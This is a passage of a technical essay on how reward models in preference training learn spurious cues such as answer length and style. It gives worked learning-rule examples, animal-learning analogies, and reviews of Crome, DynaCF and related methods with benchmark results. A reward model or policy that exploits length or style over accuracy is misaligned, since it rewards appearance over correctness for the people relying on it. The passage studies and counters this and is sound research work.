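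The same rule can describe a simplified reward model. Suppose the chosen answer is always longer and more accurate. Length is easy to detect and has a learning rate of 0.5, while accuracy has a rate of 0.1. Both strengths start at 0, and the target is 1. The first update raises length to 0.5 and accuracy to 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.4. The second raises them to 0.7 and 0.14. They settle at 0.83 for length and 0.17 for accuracy, where the error is 0.

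At that point, the model would prefer a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one by 0.83 to 0.17. The effect of further training depends on the pairs. If the chosen answer is the shorter one, the length cue's strength is subtracted in the sum, so training changes it in the opposite direction.

| Later pairs | First error | Final accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen answer still longer | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
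| equal length | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| chosen answer always shorter | 1.67 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| equally good, differing only in length | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| equal-length and equally good pairs mixed | varies | 1 | 0 |

If length still predicts the label in the later pairs, those pairs change nothing, however subtle the difference in accuracy. Equal-length pairs teach accuracy, whose strength reaches 0.71 after ten pairs and eventually 1. But they don't change the preference for length, so an accurate answer would beat a long, inaccurate one only by 1 to 0.83.

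Pairs in which the shorter answer is always better overcorrect and teach the model to prefer short answers. Pairs of equally good answers of different lengths, with a target of 0, remove the length preference but teach the model nothing about accuracy. Mixing these ties with equal-length pairs removes the length preference and teaches accuracy. A mixture in which the chosen answer is longer half the time and shorter half the time would have the same result.

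In preference training, ranking a pair correctly by length slows learning about accuracy but doesn't stop it, because the Bradley–Terry loss has no fixed target and its gradient never reaches zero. If length gives a pair a margin of 4, the pair's gradient weight is 0.018, about 28 times smaller than the initial 0.5. Replacing the reference model, as Curri-DPO does, returns the weight to 0.5 and removes the slowdown. However, if length still predicts the label, the next updates will also strengthen the preference for length.

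### Exaggerating the right feature or adding a cue

A teacher can make a contrast easier by exaggerating the relevant difference or by adding another one. For example, a teacher helping a child tell E from F could draw the bottom stroke of the E very thick, or point to the E. Schreibman (1975), in *Effects of within-stimulus and extra-stimulus prompting on discrimination learning in autistic children*, compared these two kinds of help on tasks with pictures and sounds.

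The children usually failed without help and usually learned when Schreibman exaggerated the relevant part of the stimulus. When the help was an added cue, they always failed. The results were the same for sights and sounds. One proposed reason is that some autistic children respond to only one of several cues at a time, so a child who follows the added cue learns nothing about the stimulus itself. In line with this, *Teaching Autistic Children to Use Extra-Stimulus Prompts* (1982) describes four children who could benefit from a pointing prompt only after they had practised responding to two cues together.

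Added cues are not always harmful, though. Niland (2023), in *An Assessment of Digital Stimulus Prompts to Teach Conditional Discriminations to Children*, taught three autistic children on a tablet. In one condition the correct picture moved, and in the other something pointed to it. Two children learned in about the same time with both kinds of prompt, and the third learned with neither. Three children are too few to refute Schreibman's finding, but the two who learned show that "always failed" doesn't hold for all added cues.

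Terrace's pigeons also learned to tell lines apart while the helpful colours behind them faded out. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives one reason gradual fading can work. Suppose a colour at full brightness predicts the food perfectly, with a value of 1. At half brightness it predicts only half as much, which leaves an error of 0.5. That error strengthens the lines, but it also strengthens the colour, so the two compete at every step.

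The two kinds of help correspond to two curricula for factual accuracy. In the first, only the factual error changes, from obvious to subtle, as in the one that starts with the date pair. In the second, the chosen answers are much longer at first, and the difference in length gradually disappears. Both go from easy to hard, but only the second begins by rewarding length, which is irrelevant to accuracy. Sorting an ordinary dataset by quality gap can unintentionally mix the two.

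In Pashler and Mozer's experiment with horn height, the easy trials could not teach a wrong cue in this way, because the other features varied at random. In preference data, the other features are rarely guaranteed to vary at random.

### Length and style in preference data

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to longer answers and to certain kinds of formatting. The models learned these preferences because length and formatting correlated with the chosen answers in their training data.

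Results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, show how strongly style can affect their judgments. Each question has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in several styles. In the easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer does. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model in the standard way on human preference data. It was right in 91.3% of the easy comparisons but only 41.3% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 90.3% on the easy comparisons and 49.8% on the hard ones. Three published reward models, one with 27 billion parameters, scored between 46.6% and 54.9% on the hard comparisons.

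It is less clear whether pairs with a large quality gap carry more of these cues than close pairs. Tone alone revealed the label in the easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues printed. Choosing pairs by DCRM reduced both the reward gap and the edit distance, which suggests that wide gaps tend to come with more differences of every kind. But Pang and colleagues found the reverse for embeddings in UltraFeedback.

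The risk of teaching the wrong cue comes from irrelevant differences that consistently favour the chosen answer. None of these measurements shows whether such differences favour it more consistently when the quality gap is larger.

Curricula that generate their easy pairs are more at risk of teaching the wrong cue. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, any pattern that the prompts for good or bad answers produce will predict the label. CLAIR avoids some of this problem by revising an answer instead of replacing it. Olmo 3 limits the difference in length between paired answers in some of its data.

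### Teaching a reward model which differences matter

Srivastava and colleagues developed Crome, which adds two kinds of training pairs to try to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. These pairs resemble CLAIR's, except that each targets a single quality.

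For the other kind, Crome takes two existing answers and puts them under an unrelated question. Two essays on the First World War, for instance, might appear as answers to a question about baking bread. Neither is any use, so the label is a tie. The loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A reward model that gives the longer essay a higher score therefore pays for it. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance, because any feature on which the two answers differ can enter the comparison.

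The researchers keep only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, then train a reward model on these and the original UltraFeedback pairs together. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs with answers taken from other questions.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
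| standard | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome had the best average, mostly because of its large gain in safety. On the difficult chat pairs, which are the closest to subtle preference pairs, it improved on standard training by 7 points but did worse than RRM. When the reward model was instead given both answers at once, Crome led on these pairs too.

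reWordBench tests reliance on surface features by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. When an open model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the extra pairs, accuracy on this test was 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome. Part of Crome's advantage comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered text. Standard training lost 26% of its RewardBench accuracy, RRM lost 22% and Crome lost 20%. Crome is therefore clearly more robust than standard training, but only slightly more robust than RRM.

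The reward model also picked better answers than the standard reward model. Each model chose the best of 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt. GPT-4 preferred the standard model's choice in 21.9% of cases and the other model's in 44.8%, with ties in the rest.

Every version with ties did better than the version trained only on pairs that improve or damage one quality. This fits the worked example, in which those pairs alone can teach accuracy without removing an existing preference for length. Srivastava and colleagues also tried other ties, including one in which they rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept its style. That version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

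A reward model trained with answers to unrelated questions could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still prefer longer answers when both are relevant. The results on reworded text suggest that what the model learns also applies, at least partly, to relevant answers, but rewrites that change only style test the preference for length more directly.

DynaCF, the method of Liu and colleagues, leaves the pairs alone and changes how much each one counts. Before training, simple rules produce variants of each chosen answer with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, the reward model scores the variants as well as the original. If removing the style makes a big difference to the margin, or reverses the ranking, the model is probably relying on style for that pair. With $s$ for the average change in margin plus a penalty for reversals, the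 pair's weight in the loss is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.2, and two restyled versions have margins of 0.9 and 0.8. The average change is 0.35, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.65. If the restyled margins were 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the average change would be 1.05, and the weight would fall to its minimum of 0.1.

DynaCF raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%, and the 8-billion model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed. The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 50 points to 41 for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36 for the larger one, so most of the influence of style remained. The method checks only the chosen answers, so it would miss a cue that appears in the rejected ones.

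The smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench depended greatly on when Liu and colleagues measured the reliance on style, as the next table shows.

| Measurement | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| none (standard training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Using measurements taken before training made the results worse, probably because the model had not yet learned the preferences the method was supposed to detect. Similarly, someone who sorts a curriculum in advance can avoid pairs with obvious differences in length but cannot know which cue the model will come to rely on.

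A third approach changes the reward model itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The score depends on only one part, and an extra training signal removes from the other part anything that predicts the label. Length and flattery are supposed to end up in the part that doesn't affect the score.

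The researchers report that their reward models are less sensitive to both. But the labels alone are not enough to identify which features are irrelevant. If longer answers nearly always win in the training data, length predicts the label, and training pushes information about length into the part of the model that determines the score. The method also limits how much information that part can hold. This limit may remove length as redundant, but it could just as well remove a less salient feature such as accuracy. Ties and edits that change a single quality supply the information missing from the labels.

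### Whether later pairs can undo an early shortcut

Crome and DynaCF both show that the right pairs or weights can reduce a reward model's reliance on style. Neither tests whether harder pairs can correct a preference that easy pairs taught earlier, because both apply their method to a single mixed dataset.

The closest experiment is again one of Kamin's. Two groups of rats had 16 trials that alternated between the noise and light together, followed by a shock, and the noise alone, followed by nothing, so the light was the only useful cue. Rats without earlier training soon learned this, and their ratio for the light alone was 0.13. The other group had already had 16 trials in which the noise alone led to a shock. These rats showed no sign of telling the two kinds of trial apart and did not react to the light at all. They behaved as if the noise now led to a shock only half the time.

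This result is worse than the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. If both cues have a learning rate of 0.2, eight rounds of the two kinds of trial bring the light to a strength of 0.65 in an untrained learner, and still to 0.45 in one that starts with a strength of 1 for the noise. The rule predicts a delay, but the rats seem to have learned nothing. The early cue may have affected what they noticed as well as how much error was left.

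A language model might recover more easily than the rats did, because it processes every token of both answers regardless of what it learned earlier, and it trains on thousands of preference pairs instead of 16 trials. But the rats' results are a reason to measure the recovery rather than assume it.

Some indirect evidence comes from *Curriculum-RLAIF*, which found that training worked better when it moved on to ordinary answers than when it used only the manufactured easy pairs. The later, more realistic pairs may have corrected habits learned from the easy ones, but Lin and colleagues did not measure any such habits, and finishing on realistic answers could help for other reasons.

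Starting with hard contrasts does not remove the problem either. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Robinson and colleagues found that harder examples improved a model's representation of some features but suppressed others that it had previously represented well. Hard pairs can therefore shift a model from one incomplete set of cues to another. To counter this, the researchers altered the examples during training so that the model had to use a wider range of features.

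A fairly simple experiment could test this directly in preference learning by training three reward models. The first would train on pairs with a large quality gap in which the chosen answer is always longer, then on subtle pairs in which length is unrelated to the label. The second would train on the same pairs in random order, and the third would start with large-gap pairs matched for length. Testing each model throughout training on comparisons between short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones would show whether the first model catches up with the others and how many subtle pairs it needs. The same experiment with DPO should also record the length of the model's own answers, since a preference for length matters most when it changes what the model writes.
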